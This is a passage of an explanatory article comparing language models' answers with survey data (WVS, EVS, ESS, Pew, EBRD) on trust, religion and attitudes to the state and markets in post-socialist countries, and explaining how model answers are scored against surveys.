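# Do language models represent the values of post-socialist societies accurately?

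## The countries, the surveys and the language models compared

Post-socialist societies are the countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union that lived under communist rule until 1989–1991, together with the former East Germany. For more than three decades, survey organisations have asked people there about God, strangers, governments and markets. Researchers can put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, either without specifying a country or with an instruction to answer as a Bulgarian, for example. They can then compare the two sets of answers to assess how accurately a model represents these populations, though much depends on which survey, country and kind of answer they use.

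### The countries

Twenty-nine present-day states fit the definition, counting Kosovo, whose independence some governments do not recognise. They have less in common than one might expect from the label. Fifteen were republics of the Soviet Union, from Estonia to Tajikistan. Seven were part of Yugoslavia, whose communists broke with Moscow in 1948 and ran a looser system. The other seven are Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania.

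Eleven of the twenty-nine countries now belong to the European Union. They are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Croatia, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. East Germans have been inside it since reunification in 1990. Religion divides the countries differently. Poland, Lithuania and Croatia are traditionally Catholic, while Russia, Romania, Serbia and Georgia are Orthodox. Albania, Kosovo, Azerbaijan and the five Central Asian states have Muslim majorities. In Czechia, Estonia and the former East Germany, a large part of the population has no religion. The length of communist rule also varies, from about seventy years in Russia to a little over forty in Poland. Because of these differences, a model could be right about "Eastern Europe" on average and still be badly wrong about most of the countries in it.

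### The surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981, when the political scientist Ronald Inglehart extended the European Values Study (EVS) to other parts of the world. An international association of researchers runs it, and national teams conduct the interviews, mostly face to face. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, the survey samples residents aged 18 or over who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Each country draws a random sample, usually by selecting districts, then households, then a person. The target is an "effective" sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people, and at least 1,500 in large and varied countries such as Russia.

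The EVS follows similar rules and uses the same basic sample sizes. According to the European Values Study, it has been responsible for Europe since 2017 and the WVS for the rest of the world. The two surveys share a core of questions, and ten countries ran both. The seventh WVS wave omits Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Baltic states because the EVS covered them, so a test of a language model that uses only the WVS file yields no result for these countries. The joint file covers 26 of the 29 countries, all but Kosovo, Moldova and Turkmenistan. It includes Uzbekistan, which the European Values Study lists among the additions of April 2024.

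The EVS also has a stricter translation rule for minority languages. According to the European Values Study, it requires a translation into every language spoken by at least 5 per cent of the population, while the WVS threshold is 15 per cent. The country table in *EVS 2017 (ZA7500)*, from GESIS, the German archive that keeps the data, shows interviews in Latvian and Russian in Latvia and in four languages in Georgia, but only in Russian in Belarus. Although the wave is labelled "2017", the table dates its fieldwork to late 2017 in Bulgaria, November 2020 in Ukraine and the summer of 2021 in Latvia. The Ukrainian answers therefore predate Russia's full-scale invasion.

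The European Social Survey (ESS), which a consortium of European states runs from London, has the strictest sampling of the group. It covers people aged 15 and over. Its guidelines (European Social Survey, 2022) forbid quotas, replacing a person who refuses with a willing relative, and "random route" sampling, in which interviewers pick households by following a rule about where to walk. With random routes, nobody can calculate each household's chance of selection, and interviewers can bend the route to suit themselves.

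Those guidelines also explain what an effective sample is. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so twenty interviews in one village carry less information than twenty scattered across the country. Unequal chances of selection cost precision too. The effective sample is the number of interviews divided by a "design effect" that measures both losses, and the part due to clustering is 1 + (b − 1)ρ. Here b is the average number of interviews per area, and ρ measures how alike the answers within an area are. With ten interviews per area and a ρ of 0.05, that part comes to 1.45. A country would then need 2,175 interviews to reach the ESS minimum of 1,500 effective ones. (Countries with fewer than two million people aged 15 or over need 800.)

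Round 11 of the ESS, from 2023–2024, includes Ukraine for the first time since 2012–2013, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025). The round leaves out Romania, Russia and all countries further east. Czechia took part, but its respondents filled in the questionnaire themselves, and the ESS publishes their answers in a separate file. In the other countries, half of each sample was due to complete Round 12 without an interviewer, and everyone was due to do so in Round 13, according to the European Social Survey's *Round 11 data now available* (2024). People sometimes give answers on a questionnaire that they would not give to an interviewer, so part of any shift between these rounds may come from the change in method.

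The Life in Transition Survey has the widest coverage. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments set up in 1991 to help the formerly communist economies build markets, has run it with the World Bank in 2006, 2010, 2016 and 2022–2023. The EBRD's *Life in Transition IV* reports face-to-face interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen people in each of 37 economies, including Kosovo, Moldova and every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan. Ukraine is also absent. The topics change from round to round. The EBRD's *Life in Transition Survey reports* list trust, democracy, markets and the role of government among the subjects of the first round, while the fourth turned to jobs, digital skills and the environment.

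The interviewers visited 50 localities per country and held about twenty interviews in each. If ρ is again 0.05, the 1,000 interviews in a country are about as precise as a simple random sample of 510. A result of 50 per cent then has a margin of error of more than four points either way, so a three-point gap between a model's answer and that result is not evidence that the model is wrong.

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, has surveyed the region several times. For its 2015–2016 survey of religion and national identity, it interviewed more than 25,000 randomly sampled adults face to face in 18 countries, including Greece. In 2019 it asked people in a smaller group of countries, including Poland, Hungary, Russia and Ukraine, how they judged the three decades since communism.

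| Survey | Post-socialist countries covered (of 29) | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| WVS wave 7, 2017–2022 | 11 | Poland, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Kosovo, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan |
| EVS 2017 | 22 | Kosovo, Moldova, all of Central Asia |
| ESS Round 11, 2023–2024 | 13, counting Czechia | Romania, Russia, Belarus, Moldova, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, North Macedonia, the Caucasus, all of Central Asia |
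| Life in Transition IV, 2022–2023 | 27 | Ukraine, Turkmenistan |
| Pew, 2015–2016 | 17 | Slovakia, Slovenia, Albania, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Azerbaijan, all of Central Asia |

None of these surveys covers Turkmenistan. All except Pew's 2015–2016 survey include Germany, but only as one country, so an analyst has to pick out the respondents from the former East Germany. Life in Transition IV has 1,000 German respondents, of whom fewer than 200 would be easterners if the sample followed the population. The EVS has a larger German sample, with 5,456 interviews.

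All these surveys also exclude or under-count some groups. The ESS leaves out residents of barracks, prisons and nursing homes, and anyone who is away for six months or more. In countries where a large share of the working-age population has moved abroad, such as Latvia or Bulgaria, the survey therefore covers the people who stayed.

The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024, according to its own account (World Values Survey, 2025). The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the first interviews of its next wave to December 2025. *European Social Scientists Convene in Athens to Establish New Standards* (Ņikišins, 2026) reports on data collection for ESS Round 12. Until the new data files are complete, the broadest comparisons rely on answers people gave between 2017 and 2022.

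### The cultural map

Much of the research on language models condenses survey answers into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map places each country on two axes, based on answers to ten survey items. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, reproduces the wording of these items.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Four of its five items measure how important God is in respondents' lives, whether they think abortion can be justified, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether they think more respect for authority would be a good thing. The fifth is an index based on whether they chose obedience and religious faith, or independence and determination, as qualities to teach children.

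The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. Its items cover happiness, willingness to sign a petition, whether homosexuality can be justified, whether most people can be trusted, and national priorities. On the last item, respondents who put order and stable prices first score towards survival, and those who prefer free speech and more say in government score towards self-expression.

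The axes come from factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many answers vary together. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, argue that growing wealth moves a society up and to the right, towards secular and self-expression values, while its religious and political past keeps it near societies with a similar history. They also argue that communist rule left people both more secular and more concerned with survival than their countries' income alone would predict. The typical post-socialist country therefore sits towards the upper left, although religious ones such as Romania sit lower.

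In their data, economic factors alone explained 76 per cent of the variation between countries on the survival axis, but only 33 per cent on the traditional axis. Adding cultural heritage raised these figures to 79 and 76 per cent. A model that had learned nothing about Romania except how rich it is could therefore still make a decent guess at its survival score. Its traditional score would be harder to guess this way, so getting that score right is better evidence that the model has learned something about the country.

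Later analyses, some of them by Welzel, suggested that one combined dimension might describe the map's data almost as well as two. Using one dimension would make little difference for most regions, but it would hide the combination of secular and survival values that sets many post-socialist countries apart. The map's design also includes a theory of progress. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) calls the general drift to the upper right an "emancipatory moral progression". One can reject that description and still use the coordinates as a summary of ten answers.

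### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has it predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model continues a text much as its sources would have. Populations that write a lot online, in languages the developer collected, shape it more than others do. Some of what it learns about Albania or Kyrgyzstan comes from foreigners writing in English.

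The second stage turns this into an aligned language model, one that follows instructions and behaves as its developer intends. Typically, people first write example answers for the model to imitate. Human raters, or another model applying written rules, then compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind. If most of the raters and rule-writers live in California, or follow guidelines from there, the model may also learn their views of what counts as a reasonable answer on religion or the family.

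There is some direct evidence for the first stage, from models that are now old. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models to answer 94 WVS questions as a citizen of a given country would, using 21 pairings of country and language. The share of the world's websites in a language accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in accuracy with GPT-4-turbo and 44 per cent with the newer GPT-4o. Part of that drop came from better answers in smaller languages, but GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4-turbo in some large ones, especially American English. Kazemi and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that most of GPT-4's pretraining and alignment data were in English. The correlation does not prove that text is the cause, because countries with many websites also tend to be rich, and rich countries resemble one another on half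 of the cultural map. A test of finished models also cannot show how much of the error each stage contributed.

### Three questions about accuracy

Errors of this kind do practical harm because people take advice from models. Someone in Georgia who asks whether to lend a cousin money, or whether to report an official who wants a bribe, gets an answer based on assumptions about family duty and about what happens to people who complain. The advice could be poor if those assumptions hold in Denmark but not in Georgia.

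Researchers have begun to use language models in place of survey respondents. They give a model a series of personal profiles, such as a 60-year-old woman in rural Moldova or a student in Warsaw, and treat its replies as survey responses, known as a silicon sample. The method is most attractive where real surveys are rare or impossible, as in Turkmenistan, but nobody can check the results there.

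"Accuracy" means three different things in these uses, and a model can be accurate in one sense but not the others. The first is whose values the model's answers resemble when the prompt names no country or person. These default answers matter most for the person in Georgia, who may never mention where they live. The second is whether the model describes a country's values correctly when the prompt names that country. A model whose default answers resemble those of Danes might still describe Romanian values very well.

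The third concerns the response distribution, the share of a population that gives each answer. If half of a country rates the importance of God at 10 and the other half at 1, the average is 5.5. A model that had every simulated citizen answer 5 or 6 would closely match that average, but it would wrongly show a country with no devout people or atheists.

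## What surveys find on trust, religion, the state and the market

Judging how well a model describes Romanians requires knowing how Romanians answer surveys. Their answers on religion are fairly clear. On trust, two large official or academic surveys place Romania at opposite ends of the European rankings, and a model's answers could match either.

### Trust in other people

The WVS and EVS ask whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". In their joint round of 2017–2022, about 63 per cent of Swedes said that most people can be trusted, compared with about 23 per cent of people in Russia, 17 in Bulgaria, 16 in Serbia and 12 in Romania. Albania came last, at around 3. *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian*, a ranking of countries on this question, puts Germany at 42 per cent, Estonia at 34, Ukraine at 28, Czechia and Hungary at 27 and Poland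 at 24. Low trust is not peculiar to the region. Our World in Data (2024) gives about 26 per cent for France and Italy, so Czechs and Poles are roughly as wary as the French, and the Nordic countries are unusual in all being above 60 per cent.

Pew words the question differently and gets higher numbers. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that in early 2025, 83 per cent of Swedes and a majority of Germans told telephone interviewers that most people can be trusted, while more Hungarians said that most people can't be trusted than said they can. Pew's negative answer, that most people *can't* be trusted, is harsher than saying that one should be careful with them, so presumably fewer people choose it. Some of the difference may also reflect a real rise in trust, since Pew's own figures went up by 12 points in Sweden and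 13 in Germany after 2020.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, instead asks people to rate their trust in others from 0 to 10. Dumitrescu (2025), in *Eurostat*, reports that Romanians gave an average of 7.3 in 2024, the highest in the EU, where the overall average was 5.8. Romania's average has been 7 or above since 2018. Poland also scored 7.0 or more in 2024, while Lithuania and Slovenia fell below 5. The WVS and EVS question reverses the order of three of these countries, with Lithuania (32 per cent) well ahead of Poland and far ahead of Romania. A person can give strangers a 7 and still think it wise to be careful with them, and people in different countries may understand the question differently, which makes it harder to score a model against the answers. For now, someone could cite a respectable survey to claim that Romanians are either unusually trusting or unusually distrustful.

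The Ukrainian figure of 28 per cent dates from 2020, so it may not describe wartime Ukraine. *Resilience and wartime transformation* reports that wartime Ukrainians have very high trust in relatives, friends and neighbours but still distrust political parties, bureaucrats and most state institutions. This does not prove that the 28 per cent has risen, because trusting people one knows is different from trusting "most people". But a model that describes Ukraine simply as a low-trust society would leave out the high trust that Ukrainians report in people they know.

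### Trust in parliaments, courts and police

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveyed trust in institutions in 38 countries in 2025. Nine of the countries were post-socialist: six members (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia) and three candidates for membership (Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania). Respondents rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10, and the OECD counts 6 or more as trust.

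On average, 37 per cent of people in OECD member countries trusted their parliament, according to the OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026). Latvia, Slovakia and France were below 25 per cent, while Estonia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovenia were between 25 and 50 per cent. Only five countries passed 50 per cent, and neither Sweden nor Germany was among them. Brazil had the highest share among the candidate countries, at 32 per cent, so Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania were all lower. These figures mostly come from online panels that a polling company filled by quota, a method the ESS forbids, so a gap of a few points between this survey and a face-to-face one may not reflect a difference in public opinion.

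People in OECD countries trust the police, the courts and the armed forces more than they trust politicians. The same is true in much of Central and Eastern Europe, except that trust in the courts is often low. In Croatia, 48 per cent of people trusted the police in 2025, 29 per cent the courts and 12 per cent the political parties, according to the OECD (2026). The Polish institute CBOS found that 83 per cent of Poles trusted the army and 71 per cent the police. IBRiS, another Polish pollster, put trust in the courts at 36 per cent in 2025 and distrust at 57 per cent, the highest since its series began in 2016, according to Notes from Poland's *Public distrust of courts in Poland rises to record high of 57%* (2025).

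Trust in heads of state and churches doesn't follow a regional pattern. CVVM's *Trust in Constitutional Institutions* found that 58 per cent of Czechs trusted their president late in 2025 and 28 per cent did not. CBOS found that 46 per cent of Poles trusted their president and 47 per cent distrusted him. Marica (2026), in *Survey*, reports that in January 2026 about 64 per cent of Romanians expressed high trust in the Church and almost 62 per cent in the army, while parliament ranked last.

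The OECD's 2025 survey did not include Hungary, Serbia, Ukraine or Russia. In Ukraine, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found at the end of 2024 that more than nine in ten people trusted the armed forces, while fewer than one in five trusted the parliament or the courts. In Russia, the independent Levada Center has reported since the invasion that roughly seven in ten or more trust the president and the army. Russians can go to prison for what they say about the army, so nobody knows how many give interviewers the safe answer. A model that described Russians as less trusting than Levada's figures suggest could therefore still be right about how much they actually trust these institutions.

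### Religion, the family and minorities

Post-socialist countries differ most on belief in God. Pew's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017) found that in 2015–2016, 99 per cent of Georgians, 95 per cent of Romanians and 86 per cent of Poles said they believed in God, compared with 44 per cent of Estonians and 29 per cent of Czechs. About seven in ten Czechs had no religion. In Pew's 2017 survey of western Europe, 36 per cent of Swedes and 60 per cent of Germans believed in God, which makes Czechs less religious than Swedes and places Georgians and Romanians among the most religious people in Europe.

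About 45 per cent of Polish Catholics said they went to Mass every week, but in the Orthodox countries only about one Orthodox Christian in ten attended weekly, regardless of how many believed in God. Poles may also have slightly overstated their attendance. The Polish Church counts attendance on one Sunday a year, and about 37 per cent of the Catholics obliged to attend were present in 2016 and 29 per cent in 2023. A model that answered "about 45 per cent" today would be repeating an outdated survey figure that was probably too high even at the time.

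In many of these countries, people see religion as part of their nationality. Pew asked how important it was to belong to the country's main church in order to be "truly" Georgian, Polish and so on. About 81 per cent of Georgians, 78 per cent of Serbs, 74 per cent of Romanians and 64 per cent of Poles called it very or somewhat important, compared with 21 per cent in Czechia. In Russia, 57 per cent tied Orthodoxy to being Russian, although only a small minority attend church weekly. Someone who has not attended church for years can still give this answer, and a model that infers national identity from attendance would misjudge that person.

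Attitudes to homosexuality divide Europe roughly between East and West. Pew Research Center's *10 key takeaways about public opinion in Europe* (2019) reports that 94 per cent of Swedes said society should accept homosexuality, against 14 per cent of Russians and Ukrainians. Pew's *European Public Opinion Three Decades After the Fall of Communism* (2019) gives a median of 86 per cent for western Europe and 46 per cent for Central and Eastern Europe. The eastern figure is the median for six EU members, Czechia (59 per cent), Hungary (49), Poland (47), Slovakia (44), Bulgaria (32) and Lithuania (28). Adding Russia and Ukraine lowers it to 38. How closely a model matches "the Eastern European figure" therefore depends on which countries that figure includes.

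Even larger majorities opposed same-sex marriage. Aris (2018) reports in *Attitudes to religion and minorities in Eastern Europe remain largely unreformed* that nine in ten Russians opposed it in Pew's surveys of 2015–2017. Among Estonians under 35, 61 per cent opposed it, compared with 75 per cent of older Estonians and 10 per cent of older Danes. Estonia legalised same-sex marriage from January 2024, so the Estonian figures predate a change in the law that may have shifted opinion.

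Views on abortion only partly follow religion. In the 2015–2016 survey, about 84 per cent of Czechs, 80 per cent of Bulgarians, 41 per cent of Poles and 10 per cent of Georgians wanted it to be legal in all or most cases. Only 36 per cent of Russians agreed, although Russia has few regular churchgoers and a long history of legal and very common abortion. Polish opinion shifted after a court ruling in 2020 banned most of the remaining legal abortions, and in 2023 Pew found a majority there in favour of legal abortion.

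Secular countries are not always tolerant. According to Aris, 12 per cent of Czechs would accept a Muslim into their family, far fewer than in Poland (33 per cent) or Russia (34). Catholic Croatia had the highest figure in the region, 57 per cent, ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom. A model that placed Czechs near Swedes on religion would be about right, but it would be badly wrong if it therefore gave them Swedish attitudes to Muslims.

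### The market and the state

Pew's 2019 survey is still the fullest source on how people judge the change of system, partly because it repeated questions from 1991 and 2009. Approval of the move to multiparty politics was highest in Poland and the former East Germany, at 85 per cent, and lowest in Bulgaria (54), Ukraine (51) and Russia (43), according to DW (2019). Approval of the market economy varied between countries in much the same way. In Poland 85 per cent approved and 8 per cent disapproved, according to bne IntelliNews' *30 years after fall of Berlin Wall Pew poll finds progress*. Approval was about 47 per cent in Ukraine and 38 per cent in Russia.

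These judgements go together with people's views of how living standards changed. Pew Research Center found that most Poles, Czechs and Lithuanians said most people in their country were better off than under communism, whereas more than half of Russians, Ukrainians and Bulgarians said most people were worse off. Large majorities in every country thought politicians and business leaders had gained from the change, and fewer thought ordinary people had.

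No later survey repeats the same questions across the same countries, and newer findings are scattered. In Bulgaria, 81 per cent of 807 adults told the Myara agency in November 2025 that democracy there was not yet fully realised, according to Novinite's *Bulgarians Show Low Trust in EU Security Capabilities, Survey Finds*. People who think this can still approve of the change. In its 2022–2023 survey, the EBRD found that most respondents thought they had done worse than the typical person in their country since 2016. It also calculated that the share of income inequality due to circumstances of birth had grown in much of the region, and argues that such experiences weaken support for reform.

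Regret at the end of the Soviet Union varies even among the countries that belonged to it. In 2015–2016, Pew asked people whether the break-up had been good or bad for their own country. About eight in ten Armenians and seven in ten Russians called it bad, compared with around 15 per cent of Estonians. In response to a similar question in 2019, 63 per cent of Russians agreed that it was a misfortune that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

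#### Where the 45 per cent comes from

News reports often give a single figure for the region's attachment to the state. *EBRD*, an article from the Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg, reports that 45 per cent of residents of the former socialist countries support an increase in state ownership. The figure comes from the foreword to the EBRD's *Transition Report 2020-21*, which limits it to the post-communist economies where the bank invests and cites "new survey data". The report's first chapter, *How big is the state?*, explains that the data are from the World Values Survey of 2017–2020.

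Respondents chose a number from 1 to 10, where 1 meant they completely agreed that private ownership of business should increase and 10 meant they completely agreed that government ownership should. The EBRD counted answers of 6 or more as support for public ownership and the rest as support for private ownership. The scale has no middle number, but many people take 5 to be the middle. So the 45 per cent includes people who leaned slightly towards the state, and the other 55 per cent includes people who probably meant to express no preference.

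The choice of comparison group affects the interpretation more than the coding does. Support for state ownership was 45 per cent in post-communist countries, compared with 33 per cent in advanced economies and 53 per cent in the EBRD's group of other emerging economies, which are closer to the post-communist countries in income. Comparing only with advanced economies would suggest a legacy of central planning, but most of the other emerging economies never had central planning. Post-communist support had also risen only slightly, from 43 per cent in the mid-1990s, while support in advanced economies had risen more, from 27 to 33 per cent.

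Every round of the ESS includes a question on whether the government should reduce differences in income. Large majorities agree that it should in Hungary and Slovenia, but also in Portugal and Spain, which had right-wing dictatorships until the 1970s. Support for more equality therefore does not by itself distinguish the post-socialist countries.

### What the countries share

| Country | Most people can be trusted, 2017–2022 (%) | Believe in God, 2015–2017 (%) | Society should accept homosexuality, 2019 (%) | Approve of the move to a market economy, 2019 (%) |
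|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 34 | 44 | – | – |
| Czechia | 27 | 29 | 59 | 76 |
| Poland | 24 | 86 | 47 | 85 |
| Hungary | 27 | 59 | 49 | 70 |
| Romania | 12 | 95 | – | – |
| Bulgaria | 17 | 77 | 32 | 55 |
| Serbia | 16 | 87 | – | – |
| Georgia | 9 | 99 | – | – |
| Ukraine | 28 | 86 | 14 | 47 |
| Russia | 23 | 75 | 14 | 38 |
| Germany | 42 | 60 | 86 | 83 (former East only) |
| Sweden | 63 | 36 | 94 | – |

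The first column is from the WVS and EVS, and the others are from Pew. Pew's 2019 survey did not cover Estonia, Romania, Serbia or Georgia. It included the market economy question only in the former Eastern Bloc, so Sweden has a dash in that column.

The columns on trust and homosexuality separate East from West only because of which western countries are in the table. France and Italy, at about 26 per cent on trust, would fall between Hungary and Poland, as would Greece, at 48 per cent on homosexuality. Belief in God differs by 70 percentage points between Czechia and Georgia, nearly three times the gap between Sweden and Germany. Attitudes to women's work do not divide Europe neatly either. In 2019, roughly six in ten Slovaks agreed that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, as did at least four in ten people in Poland, Bulgaria, Greece and Italy.

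A subtler resemblance is in how strongly people express a view. In Pew's 2019 survey, majorities in every country said that each of nine features of democracy, such as fair courts and free speech, was at least somewhat important. Fewer people in the East than in the West called them *very* important, and Russians were consistently the least enthusiastic. Life satisfaction shows a similar pattern. In spring 2026, 92 per cent of Poles and 95 per cent of Swedes were satisfied with their lives, according to Eurobarometer (2026), the EU's regular opinion survey. Yet 48 per cent of Swedes were very satisfied, against 14 per cent of Poles and 13 per cent of Hungarians. This tendency has plenty of exceptions, including Portugal at 5 per cent and Slovenia at 34. Still, a test that merges "very" and "fairly" would hide one of the differences a model ought to reproduce. Differences within the region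 are visible even in the merged figures, with 96 per cent of Slovenes satisfied and 64 per cent of Romanians.

### How much is due to communism

The obvious explanation for whatever these countries have in common is the system they lived under. The American political scientists Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker made the most thorough attempt to test it in *Communism's Shadow* (2017). They distinguish two possible reasons for the difference. People in post-communist countries might think differently because of conditions where they live now, such as weak parties or lower incomes. Or they might think differently because they lived through communism themselves, in which case those who lived through more of it should differ more.

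Age makes the second idea hard to test, because within one country the people who lived longest under communism are also the oldest, and old people may distrust markets everywhere. Pop-Eleches and Tucker address this by comparing people of the same age across countries. By 1991, a Russian born in 1915 had spent about 74 years under communist rule, a Pole born that year about 44 and a Spaniard none. If those years matter, the Russian should distrust markets most and the Spaniard least, after allowing for other differences between the countries.

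Pop-Eleches and Tucker found that people in post-communist countries were less supportive of democracy and markets than people elsewhere, and more supportive of state welfare. Differences in pre-communist development, demographics and present conditions did not fully account for these gaps, which were larger among people who had lived longer under communism. They found little sign of a lasting effect on attitudes toward gender equality, which communist governments also promoted, so even the strongest case for a communist legacy does not cover every attitude those governments tried to change.

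The EBRD's data on state ownership fit this account in one respect. Among people who were already adults when market reforms began, older people favour state ownership more. Among those who grew up later, age makes little difference. On its own, this pattern would reduce support as the older generations die. Support instead rose by two points, because people born in any given year became about six points more favourable between the 1990s and the late 2010s. This implies that generational change lowered support by roughly four points. Memories of communism are not among the causes the EBRD suggests for the six-point increase, which are growing inequality and the 2008 financial crisis.

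#### The German comparison

Germany offers a cleaner test because East and West Germans shared a language, a state and much else until 1945, and have lived under the same laws again since 1990. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used this comparison in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), drawing on a large German household survey. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care, on a scale from the state alone to private forces alone.

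East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived longer under communism, and it remained after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln controlled for the lower incomes in the East. The gap also shrank between the two surveys. They estimated from the speed of that change that East and West would take one to two generations, or 20 to 40 years, to agree.

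The comparison assumes that East and West Germany were alike before they were divided, and this is its weak point. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that the future East already had a larger working class and more women in work before the war. About a fifth of the East's population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left were probably less supportive of communism than those who stayed. Both facts would leave the East more favourable to the state even if forty years of communism had changed nobody's views. They explain less easily why the gap has narrowed, or why it was larger among older people.

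In 2019 Pew Research Center still found substantial differences between East and West Germans on many questions. Easterners were less satisfied with German democracy and less favourable to the EU, and majorities in both regions said that East and West had not reached the same standard of living. Yet the gap in life satisfaction had almost closed, with 59 per cent of easterners and 64 per cent of westerners rating their lives at 7 or more out of 10. In 1991, 15 per cent of easterners had done so. Life satisfaction seems to have converged well before political attitudes.

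#### Income and present-day institutions

Richer countries tend to be more trusting. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 59 per cent of people in high-income countries said that most people can be trusted, compared with 27 per cent in middle-income countries. This fits Inglehart and Welzel's argument that wealth moves societies towards self-expression values. But income cannot fully explain trust, since the distrustful outnumber the trusting in Hungary, France and Italy, which are all high-income countries. A communist past doesn't fully explain it either. In the joint WVS and EVS round, Belarus, which reformed its economy less than almost any of its neighbours, had a trusting share of 40 per cent, close to Germany's.

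The case that present conditions shape attitudes is stronger for trust in institutions. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) describes the research on democratic transitions as mixed, but concludes that people's current views of their institutions probably matter more than history. Across the member countries, 65 per cent of people who felt they had a say in what the government does trusted their parliament, compared with 19 per cent of those who felt they had none. In the candidate countries, the shares were 53 and 11 per cent. These gaps are limited evidence, because the same person answers both questions in one sitting, and someone fed up with politics may rate everything low. In Bulgaria the gap was only about half as large, and trust was low even among people who felt they had a say.

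Changes over short periods are better evidence. Distrust of the Polish courts rose significantly after Donald Tusk's coalition took office in late 2023, according to Notes from Poland. The previous government had carried out contested judicial reforms, and the new one had promised to restore the courts' independence and make them work better. The length of communist rule in Poland was the same before and after the change of government, so it cannot by itself explain the rise. Greece shows that trust can fall very low in a country that was never communist. In 2004 more than half of Greeks tended to trust their government. By 2012, in the depths of the economic crisis, 7 per cent did, and the figure never rose above 37 per cent in the following decade.

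This evidence doesn't point to a single cause for all the region's attitudes. Years under communism best explain what people expect from the state, and the performance of today's institutions best explains trust in parliaments and courts. Neither explains how religious each country is. Communist governments discouraged religion almost everywhere, and for about as long in Poland as in Czechia. But the Polish Church had come to stand for the nation during the long period when Poland had no state, while many Czechs associated their church with Habsburg rule. Georgia spent about seventy years under Soviet atheism and Estonia about fifty, yet Georgians are more than twice as likely as Estonians to believe in God.

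## How a model's answers are scored against a survey

To compare a model with a survey, researchers choose questions, put them to the model, turn its replies into a single answer or a distribution of answers, and calculate how far that result is from the survey responses. Their choices at each step affect the score. For example, changing the formula can make an accurate-looking model look poor.

### From the questionnaire to the model's answer

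In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with the respondents of ESS Round 11, using all 47 questions on values and opinions that did not refer to a particular country. Studies that place models on the cultural map use only the map's ten items. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) kept 143 WVS questions, leaving out those about income, health and personal experience, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" to make refusals less likely. A Czech respondent rates how important family is in her own life, so a model asked about "human life" is answering a slightly different question.

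Wightman and colleagues gave each model the question in English, with the answer scale and the meaning of its two ends, and asked for a whole number. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told the model it was "an average human being" and tried ten versions of this description, since small changes in wording can change the answer. Researchers add a country to the prompt to get a named-country answer, or a whole profile of a person for a silicon sample.

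A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers also need a rule for turning replies into data. Wightman and colleagues put each question to each model 20 times and kept the most frequent answer. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, instead used the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. They took the 20 most probable tokens, kept those that were answer letters, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gives 60 per cent to A, 20 per cent to B and 20 per cent to words that would begin a refusal, the recorded distribution is 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, with no record of the possible refusal.

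Another option is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites evidence from Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) that models are better at describing a distribution of answers than at reproducing it by answering as individuals. A model whose simulated respondents match the survey poorly may therefore still contain a fair amount of information about the country.

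### Scoring one answer against one person

Wightman and colleagues calculate an alignment score for each respondent and question:

alignment = 1 − |a − m| / R

The score for each question is 1 − |a − m|/R, where a is the respondent's answer, m is the model's answer and R is the number of answer options. For example, the ESS asks people to rate from 0 to 10 whether most people can be trusted, which gives eleven options. If the respondent's answer is 3 and the model's is 6, the score is 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. Averaging over questions gives a score for each person, and averaging those scores over people gives a score for the country.

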